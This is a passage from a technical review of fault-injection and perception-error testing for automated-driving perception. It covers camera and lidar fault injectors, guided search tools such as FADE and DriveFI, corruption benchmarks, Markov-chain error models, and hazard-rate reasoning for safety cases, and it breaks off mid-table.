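The AVFI experiments used CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving, and a driving agent with one front camera. AVFI intercepts each camera image, alters it and passes it to the agent's network. Jha and colleagues measured how often the agent completed its journey in time, how many violations it committed per kilometre, and how long after the injection the first violation occurred. Success rates and violations varied more between tests when sensor faults were injected. The researchers call the results preliminary and present them in graphs without stating the values, so they are hard to compare with later studies.

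Jha and colleagues considered such agents too simple to represent production vehicles and tested Nvidia's own driving system in a simulator. Their tool, Kayotee, mainly injects bit flips and wrong values into software variables. Its only camera faults, random noise and a covered part of the image, came from AVFI. They published no numerical results because the system was proprietary, but they addressed a problem that affects all such experiments. In closed-loop simulation, where the vehicle's actions change what it perceives next, two runs can differ even without a fault, so a single reference run is not enough. They used many reference runs and counted a value as abnormal only if it fell outside the range expected from them.

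Ceccarelli and Secci tested six object detectors on street photographs from KITTI, a standard collection for automated driving. They measured *average precision*, which falls when a detector misses cars or reports cars that are not there. A detection counted only if the reported box overlapped the true one by at least 70%. On clean images, the four detectors that use a single camera scored between 86% and 89%.

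When each pixel was averaged over a 10-by-10 square, no detector scored above 60%, although a person could still make out the cars. Up to 500 dead pixels lowered scores by at most about four percentage points. Rain on the lens lowered the average scores of the single-camera detectors to between 67% and 74%, but scores varied widely across the five rain pictures. One detector scored 87% with the mildest picture and 21% with the worst. These scores therefore reflect the particular pattern of drops more than the effect of rain in general.

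Ceccarelli and Secci then tested 17 failures on a camera-only driving agent in CARLA. They ran the agent 150 times with each failure and 150 times with clean images, 2,700 runs in all, and ended a run if the car collided or ran out of time. The agent had 4 collisions with clean images and 5 with a single dead pixel. Even with a completely black image, it finished some runs on straight roads because it kept driving and nothing was in the way, so an agent can pass a test on an easy route even when it sees nothing.

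Most collisions happened in turns. The agent could usually still detect a vehicle directly ahead but could not work out its own path around a corner. In a few runs it stopped for another vehicle and never set off again, which avoided a collision but still counted as a failed run.

Black images, blur, noise, condensation and a scratched lens harmed the agent's driving the most. Its developers had included blurred and noisy images in its training, but this did not protect it against the stronger versions in the test. The effect of the scratched lens is also surprising, since most scratches had little effect on the detectors. However, the driving test used only one of the 16 scratch pictures, at a much lower resolution, so the two kinds of system can't be compared fairly. Still, a good score on separate images does not guarantee safe driving with the same type of fault.

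### Searching for dangerous settings

Most fault settings are harmless in most traffic situations, so some researchers search for harmful ones. Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018), in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, first analysed which situations would be hazardous for openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, then injected faults into its sensor data in those situations. This covered more hazards than random injection. The guided search in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* also outperformed random injection and took less than four hours.

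FADE, the tool that Tian and colleagues built, applies guided search to 16 types of camera fault and 8 types of lidar fault. They tested it on Baidu's Apollo, which processes camera and lidar data with separate networks and then combines the results. For each fault, they generated 100 traffic scenarios and followed the same procedure:

1. Run the scenario without a fault, and continue only if the vehicle drives safely.
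2. Run it again with several random settings of the fault.
3. Keep the settings that most reduce the time to a possible collision or push the vehicle furthest off its normal path.
4. Combine and slightly change these settings, and repeat until the best ones stop changing.

The first step ensures that the fault, not the scenario, caused any violation. Violations included collisions, blocking other road users, speeding, running a red light and failing to reach the destination. The table gives the average number of violations over ten repetitions.

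| Camera fault | Violations | Lidar fault | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 0.6 | Wrong direction | 95.0 |
| Wrong position | 0.6 | Wrong position | 90.6 |
| Broken lens | 34.2 | Lost beams | 60.8 |
| Too much light | 28.1 | Too much light | 65.7 |
| Raindrops | 10.2 | Rain, snow or dirt | 85.8 |

Apollo tolerated slight camera faults well but was far more vulnerable to lidar faults, because it uses the point cloud directly to locate and avoid obstacles. A wrong colour balance in the camera caused trouble only at traffic lights, where lidar could not help because it does not measure colour. When the fault tinted the image red, Apollo misread a green light as red and stopped. When it tinted the image yellow, Apollo misread a yellow light as green and drove on.

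Worn-out lidar beams caused fewer violations than most outside interference. Tian and colleagues suggest that as a lidar slowly deteriorates, the system can adapt by relying more on other sensors. Their experiment does not test this explanation, because each run covers a short drive rather than months of wear. The result may depend just as much on how many beams the search could switch off.

FADE found more violations than random settings did in the same scenarios. Because its search is guided, the counts do not estimate how often a fault causes harm.

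### When a second sensor helps

Fusing camera and lidar data can hide a fault in one sensor if the other provides the missing information. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) covered parts of the input to a fused detector. The lidar largely made up for a covered camera because it still supplied the objects' positions, but covering the lidar reduced the detector's range. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) also found that camera faults did less damage than lidar faults, and attributed this to fusion methods relying mainly on lidar.

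*MambaFusion* (2026) reports that a fused detector kept 85.2% of its normal average precision when the cameras failed completely and 67.3% when the lidar did. The developers had trained it for such failures by randomly blanking out a sensor. They claim that the remaining performance preserves essential safety margins, but average precision does not measure braking distances or collisions.

Without such preparation, a fused detector can do badly when one sensor fails. Many detectors convert both sensors' data into a shared overhead map of the surroundings, and a network combines the two sets of data in each part of the map. If that network has been trained only on good data from both sensors, it has not learned to ignore one of them. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) describes a substantial loss of performance in such designs when camera or lidar data are missing or corrupted, and adds a module to handle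 these cases. *SARFusion* (2026) instead chooses for each object whether to rely on the camera, the lidar or both. It criticises many existing defences for focusing on corruptions their designers defined in advance.

Stereo cameras show most clearly how one bad input can spoil a combined result. A stereo detector calculates distance from how far an object shifts between the left and right images:

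distance = focal length × camera spacing ÷ shift.

With a focal length of 700 pixels and two cameras half a metre apart, an object 30 metres away shifts by 11.7 pixels between the two images. If a fault makes the software measure 10.7 pixels, the calculated distance becomes 32.7 metres, an error of more than half the length of a car, even though the object's outline in the image hardly changes.

Ceccarelli and Secci injected coloured fringes into the images from one camera of a stereo pair. A faulty image processor can leave such fringes along the edges of objects. The detector DSGN's score for boxes in the flat image fell from 90% to 58%, but its score for boxes in three-dimensional space fell from 71% to 1%. Yet the stereo detectors withstood lens flare better than the single-camera ones. Flare usually covers a small part of one image, so the other camera can still capture what it hides,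 while fringes alter edges throughout the image.

A missing signal is often easier to handle than a plausible wrong one. Software can detect that a lidar has stopped sending data and ignore it, but a lidar that has turned by one degree still delivers a complete, sharp point cloud. If the camera and lidar then disagree about an object's position, the software can't settle it by majority vote, whereas the FTMP's processors voted in groups of three.

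Redundancy also fails when one cause affects both sensors. Tian and colleagues injected camera and lidar faults with a shared cause and found that strong light, which overexposes the camera and overloads the lidar's receiver, significantly increased the number of violations.

### Corruption benchmarks

Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C in 2019 as a standard test for comparing the robustness of different networks. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and fog, to the test images of ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset. Each kind has five levels of severity, which gives 75 versions of every image.

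To score a network on one corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich added up its error rates at the five severity levels and divided the sum by that of AlexNet, an older network. The final score is the average over all 15 corruptions, with AlexNet at 100. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, so it made fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but it also made fewer on clean ones, with an error rate of 23.9% compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured only the additional errors that corruption caused, they found hardly any progress from AlexNet to the ResNet networks.

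Researchers still use ImageNet-C. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) evaluates a new method on it, on a successor with ten other corruptions, and on a set whose 12 corruptions take account of a scene's three-dimensional shape. It also uses COCO-C, which applies the same idea to object detection. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) concludes that noise and altered images remain a significant challenge even for large general-purpose vision networks. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a test of models that process both images and text, in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated, so a designer cannot assume that the most accurate network will also be the most robust to a dirty lens.

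A good benchmark score can also be misleading if the network was trained on the benchmark's corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to do this, because they wanted to test networks on unfamiliar corruptions. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) warns that such training can make a network good at handling only specific corruptions.

*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) argues that the choice of corruptions matters too. If networks that handle one corruption well also tend to handle another well, the two overlap, and a benchmark that includes both counts much the same ability twice. Three of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions are types of noise, and ResNet-50 scored 80, 82 and 83 on them. Noise therefore makes up a fifth of the total, although nobody has shown that it accounts for the same share of image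 problems on the road.

### How realistic are the settings?

The severity levels have the same weakness. Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness weights corruptions by their real-world frequency, but their benchmark weights all five levels equally. Suppose a network's error rates in fog are 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 80% at levels 1 to 5. The equally weighted average is 38%. If nine foggy days in ten are at level 1 and the rest at level 2, the average is 11%. The levels also have no physical unit, such as visibility in metres, so researchers cannot work out the correct weights from weather records.

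At the highest level of corruption severity, an error may not indicate a weakness in the network. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C because the corruption often obscures the object. An experimenter can check whether the objects are still recognizable by asking people to label the corrupted images.

Libraries of sensor faults use more realistic causes, but their settings are also largely chosen by judgement. Ceccarelli and Secci could not assign credible risk ratings to the sensor failures they studied because reference data did not exist. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the range of settings could affect their results. They argue that FADE explores any range thoroughly, but if the range is too wide, a thorough search will find violations at settings that never occur in practice. Neither study reports fitting its settings to records of failed sensors from vehicles in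 service.

FADE's results suggest that the range of fault settings can matter a lot. Rain on both the camera and the lidar caused an average of 38.7 violations, fewer than half the 85.8 for rain, snow or dirt on the lidar alone. Adding a camera fault is unlikely to have made Apollo safer, so the lidar-only fault probably included harsher settings, such as a covering of mud.

Tian and colleagues also tested some faults on a real vehicle running Apollo. They covered parts of the lens with paper, scattered coloured confetti on it, turned or moved the lidar, and shone a powerful flashlight at the sensors. They used cardboard boxes to represent other road users. For each fault, they staged ten scenarios that had led to violations in simulation, and repeated the selection five times. On average, the share of these violations that also occurred on the real vehicle ranged from 60% for a covered lens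 to 92% for strong light.

This is good evidence that the simulated vehicle responds to these faults much as the real one does, but it does not show that confetti resembles the dirt that collects on real lenses. The team also selected only faults that had caused many violations in simulation, so the experiment could not reveal faults that are harmless in the simulator but dangerous on the road.

Some faults would be fairly easy to calibrate. A workshop can measure how many degrees a lidar has turned, and a vehicle can record how many frames it loses and for how long. With enough records, an experimenter could inject the angles and delays that occur in service, weighted by frequency. Dirt and raindrops are harder to calibrate because no single number describes where they are on a lens and how much of the view they hide.

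## What do wrong perception outputs do to a vehicle?

Experimenters can also alter only the list of objects that perception passes to the planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed. They can delete an object, shift its position or delay the report. A closed-loop simulation then shows whether the car still stops in time.

Injecting errors into the object list saves a lot of computing, because the simulator already has every object's position and doesn't need to render camera images or run a network on them. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) estimates that these two steps increase computation by an order of magnitude, and adds that rendered images correspond poorly to real ones. The same injector works with any sensor or network that produces a list of objects. The result is a collision or a safe stop, which is closer to what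 a safety engineer needs to know than a detection score.

However, the experiment doesn't show what causes such errors or how often they occur. Suppose a pedestrian is removed from the list for one second, and 30% of such injections lead to a collision. To calculate the risk per hour of driving, an analyst must also know how often the real system loses a pedestrian for a second in such a situation.

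### Which errors change the driving?

Many perception errors do not change the vehicle's behaviour. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a detector that misses a vehicle in the next lane, or mistakes it for a pedestrian, without decisively affecting planning.

*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) measures how perception outputs affect braking decisions, using nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. It compares a detector at two image resolutions, 320 and 640 pixels. A higher resolution normally improves a detector's score, but here it improved the braking decision in only 4.5% of 34,149 frames. In a subset of 765 scenes, the higher resolution changed the decision in 2,620 frames, and 47.7% of those changes were for the worse.

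That comparison treats each frame separately. In a closed loop, braking late in one frame leaves the car faster and closer to the obstacle in the next, so small errors can add up, although the planner can also correct them. Experimenters therefore measure the outcome of a whole drive. Collisions are the clearest measure, but they are rare, so most studies also record the minimum distance to another road user. Time to collision, the distance divided by the closing speed, also accounts for speed, which matters because a one-metre gap that is harmless in a slow queue is alarming at 15 metres a second.

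### Modelling the errors

Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, define a *perception error model* as a component that receives the true objects *W* and returns the perceived ones, W + E, where *E* is the error. It replaces the sensors and the perception software together. The errors can take several forms:

- *Omission*: the list lacks an object that is there.
- *Invention*: the list contains an object that does not exist.
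- *Wrong properties*: the object has the wrong position, size, speed or class.
- *Change over time*: an object disappears and returns, or its class switches from one frame to the next.

*Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) instead divides perception errors into random jumps, measurement noise and bounded bias. The difference between noise and bias matters for the planner. Averaging over frames removes most of the error if the reported distance varies by a metre in either direction, but does not help if every report is a metre too long.

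False detections, in which the perception system reports an object that isn't there, are the hardest errors to model. A model can base the probability of missing a real car on the car's distance, its size and how much of it is hidden, all of which the simulator knows, but it has no such data for a car that doesn't exist. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) explains that false detections often have causes outside the road users in the scene, and leaves them for future work. Piazzoni and colleagues' model does not generate them either. A simulated car using either model never brakes for something that isn't there, so the experiment cannot test whether needless braking is dangerous.

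### Why runs of misses matter

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. If the misses were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

Now suppose misses come in runs. After a missed frame, the chance of missing the next one is 90%, and after a successful frame it is about 1.1%. The detector still misses about 10% of frames overall, because 0.011/(0.011 + 0.1) is about 0.1. But the probability of missing all of a given ten consecutive frames is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or 3.9%.

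At 20 frames a second, ten frames last half a second. The detector whose misses come in runs would have a gap at least this long about every 13 seconds, while the one with independent misses would have one about every 18 years of continuous operation. Both have the same miss rate, so a test that reports only this rate cannot show the difference.

Real missed detections tend to occur in consecutive frames because their causes persist. A pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van is still half hidden 50 milliseconds later. Short gaps often do no harm, since tracking software can keep an object on its list for a while after the last detection. An injector that decides at random, independently for each frame, whether to drop a detection therefore rarely produces gaps too long for tracking to bridge.

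### An error model from recorded data

The two-state model in this example is a *Markov chain*, and Piazzoni and colleagues fitted such chains to real data. They replayed nuScenes recordings through Apollo's perception software and compared its object lists with the dataset's labels. They divided the car's surroundings into zones 30 degrees wide and 10 metres deep, and distinguished four levels of visibility. For each combination they estimated seven parameters, two for the chain and five for the position error. For zones with few examples, they also used information from neighbouring zones.

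The position error multiplies the true distance by a random factor and adds a random angle to the true direction. For a pedestrian 30 metres away, a factor of 1.1 adds three metres to the distance, and an error of two degrees shifts the reported position about one metre sideways, which can be enough to move it out of the car's path.

Piazzoni and colleagues fitted one model to the front camera alone, one to the lidar alone and one to all sensors together. They connected each model to Apollo's planner in a simulator and ran three scenarios 500 times each. They considered a distance of less than one metre as severe as a collision. With the camera model, the car came that close in 99.2% of runs when a pedestrian stepped into the road, in 61.6% when it followed a slower vehicle, and in 59.0% when it faced both. It never came that close with the lidar model or the all-sensor model.

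The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the others, but its large position errors prevented the planner from recognising the coming collision, so the detection rate alone would have been misleading. The scenario with two obstacles was less dangerous than the one with the pedestrian alone because the car drove more slowly behind the other vehicle.

Even with no close encounters in 500 runs, the true rate could be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence, which would be far too high for a pedestrian crossing. The Markov chains also simplify the timing. The labels come only twice a second, so they contain little information about shorter gaps. In a Markov chain, the chance that a series of misses ends does not depend on how long it has lasted, but a detector that does not recognise an overturned lorry may miss it during the whole approach.

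### DriveFI: finding the dangerous moment

A wrong output does most harm when the vehicle has little room to spare. DriveFI, the tool presented in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, uses this to choose its injections. It calculates the spare room as

δ = d_safe − d_stop,

where d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop at the highest comfortable deceleration.

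Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres a second and can brake comfortably at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 metres to stop. If the nearest obstacle is 23 metres away, δ is 23 − 22.5 = 0.5 metres. A fault that raises the speed to 15.3 metres a second lengthens the stopping distance to 23.4 metres, so δ falls to −0.4. The same fault would hardly matter if the obstacle were 60 metres away. A negative δ does not guarantee a collision, because the car may still be able to brake harder.

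DriveFI predicts δ with a *Bayesian network*, a model of how the probability of each variable's value depends on other variables. Its links follow the flow of data through the driving software, from the perceived objects through the planner to the throttle, brake and steering, over three successive time steps. The developers trained it on simulated drives with and without injected faults. The search then has four steps:

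1. Simulate a drive without faults and record the variables at each moment.
2. For each moment and each type of fault, set the affected variable to its faulty value in the Bayesian network and calculate the car's most likely motion one step later.
3. Calculate δ from that motion, and keep the fault if δ was positive without it and is zero or negative with it.
4. Inject the selected faults in the simulator, one per run.

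In the second step, DriveFI must treat the faulty value as an outside intervention. Full throttle normally indicates that the road ahead is clear, because the planner accelerates when it is, but full throttle caused by a fault is not evidence about the road. DriveFI therefore cuts the links from the variable's usual causes and keeps the links to its effects.

The developers first tried random injection on Nvidia's DriveAV and on Apollo. In 2,400 runs with bit flips in the graphics processor, 1.9% of the faults silently changed the driving commands and 7.35% made the software crash or hang, but none led to a safety hazard. Randomly changing single outputs of the software modules caused no hazards either. New sensor data arrived 7.5 times a second and replaced most wrong values before they did harm. DriveAV also had a separate network that detected free road, which protected the car when an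 obstacle vanished from the list of detected objects.

Persistent errors were more dangerous. The driving software usually compensated for excess throttle by braking, but in one Apollo drive the injector held the throttle at its maximum for 30 consecutive frames at a moment that left the car too little time to stop.

The guided search covered three urban drives with Apollo in CARLA. Of the 561 single faults it selected, 460 (82%) caused a hazard, which the developers defined as coming within one metre of an object ahead or straying 0.8 metres from the lane centre. In 95% of these cases, the car hit a pedestrian. The hazards clustered in 68 of 7,200 moments, typically when the software first registered a pedestrian or began to brake.

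Only some of the selected faults were perception errors. Of the selected faults, 24% affected the throttle, 18% the input to the controller that smooths the commands, and 15% the class of an obstacle after sensor fusion. DriveFI's results therefore describe the whole driving system rather than perception alone.

Its speed advantage is large, but smaller than the developers claim. Each drive has 2,400 moments and 41 types of fault, so there are 98,400 possible injections. At nine minutes each, they would take 615 days. (The paper also gives 272 days, which does not fit this calculation.) The developers divide the 615 days by the four hours of calculation to get a 3,690-fold acceleration. But simulating the selected faults took another 54 hours, which reduces the ratio to about 250, not counting the training runs.

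Random injection is also more promising than its failure to find hazards suggests. The three drives offer 295,200 possible single faults, and about one in 640 of these (460 in total) is a known hazard. At nine minutes per run, random draws from the same list should find a hazard about every four days. The guided search may also have missed some hazards, because the developers did not simulate the faults it rejected.

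The simulated traffic limits the results further. The car never changed lanes. No vehicle followed it either, so sudden braking for a falsely detected obstacle could not cause a rear-end collision, as it might on a motorway. The safety calculation also assumes a flat road and tyres that do not skid.

### Six kinds of wrong output at one intersection

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, revised 2026) compares six kinds of perception error in the same situation. An automated car has to cross a one-way street without traffic lights while five vehicles with right of way approach from the left at up to 54 kilometres an hour. A simple controller predicts when the intersection will be free and adjusts the speed so that the car arrives in the middle of a suitable gap.

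The researchers analysed 18,356 simulated crossings, 8,695 without injected errors and 9,661 with them. All runs included ordinary sensor noise, so perception was imperfect even without injected errors. About 1% of the baseline runs, those without injected errors, ended in a collision, and the average minimum distance to another vehicle was 8.62 metres.

The table gives the *odds ratio* for each error, which is the odds of a collision with that error divided by the odds in the baseline. When collisions are this rare, an odds ratio of 5 means roughly five times as many collisions. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

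| Error | What the injector does | Odds ratio for a collision | Reduction in minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | Removes one vehicle | 5.20 (3.91–6.88) | 1.42 m |
| Blind region | Removes every vehicle in a sector 40 to 60 degrees wide | 4.92 (3.69–6.54) | 1.85 m |
| Angular drift | Rotates all positions by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.52 (1.94–3.27) | 1.72 m |
| Phantom | Adds a vehicle that does not exist | 2.23 (1.53–3.17) | 1.60 m |
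| Latency | Delays the data by about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds | 1.81 (1.11–2.81) | 1.11 m |
| Linear drift | Multiplies all distances to the intersection by one random factor between 0 and 2 | 1.46 (0.68–2.74) | 1.52 m |

Linear drift shortened the minimum distance without a statistically significant rise in collisions. Nascimento and colleagues suggest that the error used up part of the safety margin, but that the scenario was not demanding enough for this to cause crashes. The small sample is a simpler explanation. Linear drift had only one configuration, so it had only about 480 runs. At the baseline rate, five or six of these would end in a collision anyway, and an odds ratio of 1.46 adds only two or three. The confidence interval includes both a clear reduction in the odds of collision and more than a doubling. Minimum distance is much easier to measure precisely because every run contributes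 a value.

The injected errors may not have caused the shorter distances at all. The researchers injected some errors permanently and others intermittently. For a permanent error, the program determined once, at the start of the run, whether to activate it, with a probability of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%. On average, only about 18% of these runs contained an active error, yet the average minimum distance across all the permanent-error runs was 1.73 metres below the baseline. If the runs without an active error behaved like the baseline, those with one would have had to fall below it by about 9.5 metres on average, more than the 8.62 metres available.

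Raising the injection probability from 1% to 50% hardly changed the loss of distance, which was 1.62 metres at the lowest setting and 1.77 at the highest. This is also what one would expect if the two sets of runs differed in some other way, such as timing. A control experiment with the injection module switched on and the probability set to zero would show whether they did. Until then, the shorter distances under linear drift are weak evidence of a hidden risk.

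The collision results are more convincing because the odds of a collision rise with the probability of injection. The odds ratio was 0.64 at 1% and 1.00 at 5%, neither significantly different from the baseline, and 2.36, 3.47 and 8.53 at the higher probabilities. These figures understate the danger of an active permanent error because they average over many runs without one.

Permanent errors also raised the odds of a collision more than intermittent ones, by a factor of 3.86 compared with 2.34. For intermittent errors, the program chose at random in each cycle of about 14.5 milliseconds whether to inject the error, so even at a probability of 50%, an error would almost never last half a second. The experiment therefore covers permanent errors and ones that flicker on and off, but not errors that last a few frames or seconds.

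### What one intersection can support

Wrong object lists can cause collisions with this controller, and missing information was especially harmful in this experiment. The six errors may rank differently elsewhere. Rotating the positions 25 degrees to the right raised the odds of a collision more than sevenfold, while no rotation to the left changed them significantly. All the traffic came from the left, so mirroring the road would presumably reverse this result.

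The choice of vehicle mattered just as much. Removing or inventing the first vehicle in the row raised the odds about sixfold, but doing the same with the third lowered them to about a quarter of the baseline. Researchers who targeted only the third vehicle might have concluded that such errors make driving safer.

The measures can also favour errors that make the car too cautious. If the car found no gap and stopped indefinitely, the run ended without a collision. A run in which a falsely detected vehicle blocks the crossing forever therefore counts as safe, although it would leave a real car stranded in traffic. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future experiments report unsuccessful crossings, time to collision and the number of errors that became active. They also advise against generalising the size of the effects beyond this scenario.

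### Do simulated errors lead to the same driving as real ones?

Piazzoni and colleagues consider a perception error model valid only if the vehicle behaves with it as it would with the real perception software. The easiest way to check this is to run both in a simulator. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* reports that a substitute for the full detector had similar precision and recall, led to similar trajectories, and ran several times faster.

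*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) tests such predictions for an emergency braking system in CARLA. The researchers drove towards a parked car at constant speed and recorded how often a YOLOv11 network recognised it at each distance. They used these rates to predict the probability that the system would avoid a collision, then measured that probability in simulated drives using the network itself.

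With a confidence interval around each detection rate, the predicted range always contained the measured safety probability, whatever distance steps were used. The range from an earlier method without confidence intervals never did. If a network recognises a car in 18 of 20 images, its true detection rate may well be 75% instead of 90%, and a model that ignores this will predict too narrow a range. A range can also contain the measured value merely because it is wide, so its width matters too.

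Simulating perception errors can reveal accidents that tests with perfect perception miss. *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* (2020) compares the plans a planner makes when given the outputs of a real perception and prediction network, simulated errors, or perfect information. In one example, a wrong motion prediction from the real network causes the planner to hit a pedestrian. The collision also occurs with simulated errors, but not with perfect information. These are selected examples, so they show that the method can find such accidents, but not how often it predicts them correctly.

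A model fitted to simulated images also inherits any difference between those images and real ones. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) measures this difference with an image similarity score, where 1 means identical. Purely simulated camera images scored 0.21 against real ones. Mixed reality, which combines a physical vehicle with virtual elements, scored 0.93 and reduced the lidar error by more than 60%. The obstacles stood only 40 to 120 centimetres away, so the figures may not hold at road distances.

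Recorded data avoid this problem, and researchers still use them. *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (Zhu and Feng, 2025) uses both nuScenes and simulated lidar data for MIDAR, a model that adds perception errors to traffic simulators. But recordings cover only the conditions in which they were made. The first 85 scenes of nuScenes include none at night or in rain, so an error model fitted to them would lack data on both conditions. The other 765 scenes include 99 at night and 165 in rain.

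A recording also does not change in response to what the vehicle under test does. A human drove the recording car and usually kept a safe distance, so the data contain few examples of a pedestrian two metres from the bumper. A simulated car that has already made a mistake may get that close, and the error model then has to extrapolate.

The closed-loop comparisons with an actual detector used simulated images. Piazzoni and colleagues fitted their model to real recordings but did not compare the resulting driving with a physical vehicle's. They acknowledge that proper validation would require physical tests, and that checking the size and distribution of the errors is easier but less effective. A test track with a dummy pedestrian would allow a direct comparison, at least for the few situations that engineers can stage safely.

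## What can injection results contribute to a safety case for learned perception?

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Injection results are easiest to use in one when engineers can state exactly what the system must do. On MARS, a node had to send a correct message, a recognisably wrong one or nothing, so a comparator could classify every run without human judgement. NRC's *Development of a Fault Injection-Based Dependability Assessment Methodology for Digital I&C Systems*, which a University of Virginia team wrote for the US nuclear regulator in 2012, describes injection as valuable because it compares what a system is supposed to do with what it does.

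Learned perception has no complete specification. "Report every pedestrian" is a clear requirement in words, but nobody can write rules that determine from pixel values whether an image contains a pedestrian, which is why engineers train a network instead. Labelled images take the place of the missing rules, but they cover only the situations someone recorded and labelled.

A network also makes mistakes when nothing is broken. A detector can miss a pedestrian in a dark coat even when the processor passes all its checks and runs the correct code with the weights that training produced. This is a functional insufficiency, a limit of the intended function that can cause harm without any fault. A parity check or a second copy of the network would not detect the miss, because the stored bits are correct and both copies miss the same pedestrian.

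### When the reference run is wrong too

Because a detector can be wrong even in the reference run, a bit-flip study has four possible results for every object that is really in the scene:

| Reference run | Run with a fault | Compared with the reference run | Compared with the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Found | No effect | Correct |
| Found | Missed | Corruption | Wrong |
| Missed | Missed | No effect | Wrong |
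| Missed | Found | Corruption | Correct |

Suppose the test images contain 1,000 pedestrians and the detector finds 950 of them when no fault is injected. With a fault, it loses ten of the 950 but finds two that it missed before. The fault has changed 12 results, or 1.2%, relative to the fault-free reference run. The detector now misses 58 of the 1,000 pedestrians, or 5.8%, including 48 that it also missed without the fault.

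In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) flipped single bits in three object detectors. They matched each detection to the labelled objects, then counted an image as silently corrupted if the number of false detections or missed objects differed from the fault-free run and no infinity or NaN had appeared. By this measure, between 0.4% and 1.8% of flips in activations caused silent corruption, as did between 1.5% and 4.2% of flips in weights. They acknowledge that the measure also counts flips that correct a mistake, but accept this because it had little effect on their results.

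The measure can also understate a fault's effect because it compares only totals. If a fault makes the detector lose one pedestrian and find another it had missed, the number of missed objects stays the same, and the image counts as unaffected.

Comparison with the reference run is still the right way to isolate what a fault changes, but a safety case also needs the total number of mistakes and a measure that suits the hazard. Average precision can make a fault's effect look larger or smaller than it is. With one weight flip per image, YOLOv3's average precision on KITTI street images fell from 89.4% to 34.4%. In an example with the same detector and images, only 3.2% of 1,000 images had corrupted predictions, but those predictions included dozens of false objects per image with very high scores, which sharply lowered average precision.

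Faster R-CNN, another detector, showed the opposite effect. Bit flips in its activations changed average precision by less than 0.1%, but 0.7% of the images lost more than 30% of their correct detections. Average precision alone would have made the detector seem almost immune to these faults. Qutub and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both how often faults corrupt an image's detections and how severe the corruption is.

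### The hazard rate as a sum

A simple sum shows how much hardware faults matter beside ordinary misperception:

H = λ × p × s₁ + r × s₂

- *H* is the rate of harmful events per hour of driving.
- λ is the rate of hardware faults per hour.
- *p* is the chance that a hardware fault leads to a wrong perception output.
- *s₁* is the chance that such a wrong output leads to harm.
- *r* is the rate of misperceptions per hour without a hardware fault.
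- *s₂* is the chance that one of these misperceptions leads to harm.

Suppose a vehicle has one hardware fault per million hours (λ = 10⁻⁶), and 1% of these faults cause a wrong output. That gives 10⁻⁸ wrong outputs per hour. Suppose also that, even without hardware faults, the vehicle has one serious misperception per 10,000 hours (*r* = 10⁻⁴). If a wrong output and a misperception are equally likely to cause harm, hardware faults account for about 0.01% of harmful events.

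In an invented example, each car in a fleet of a million drives one hour a day. Across the fleet, hardware faults cause about four wrong outputs a year, and misperception without a fault causes about 36,500. Reducing ordinary misperception by 1% would prevent about 365 wrong outputs a year, roughly a hundred times as many as a perfect defence against hardware faults would prevent.

The assumption of equal harm is questionable, because a permanent hardware fault can cause unusually persistent errors. Qutub and colleagues held exponent bits at 1 while YOLOv3 processed 126 consecutive frames, about four seconds of driving. They counted a false object as persistent if it remained for at least 10 of 15 frames (half a second). After adjusting for all 32 bits, they found that 3% of weight faults and 1.8% of activation faults created a persistent false object. For weight faults, these objects covered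 more than 83% of the image on average. Tracking software can filter out a false object that lasts one frame, but probably not one that fills most of the view for half a second.

Even so, *s₁* cannot exceed 1, so with these figures the hardware term is at most 10⁻⁸ per hour. It would equal the other term only if fewer than one ordinary misperception in 10,000 led to harm. That is conceivable if *r* counts every missed object, since most missed objects do not affect the driving. Both terms must therefore count only misperceptions of comparable seriousness.

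The comparison also changes with the type of fault. If mud or water covers the lens once every 100 hours and has the same 1% chance of causing a wrong output, sensor faults add another 10⁻⁴ per hour, as much as ordinary misperception. An analyst should therefore give each class of fault its own term. Mistakes in code and training are in the system from the start, so they have no arrival rate, and *r* already includes their effects when it is measured in test drives without hardware faults.

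Injection can supply some of these quantities:

| Quantity | Can injection estimate it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| λ | No | Field records or beam tests |
| *p* | Yes, for the faults injected | Evidence that real faults are similar |
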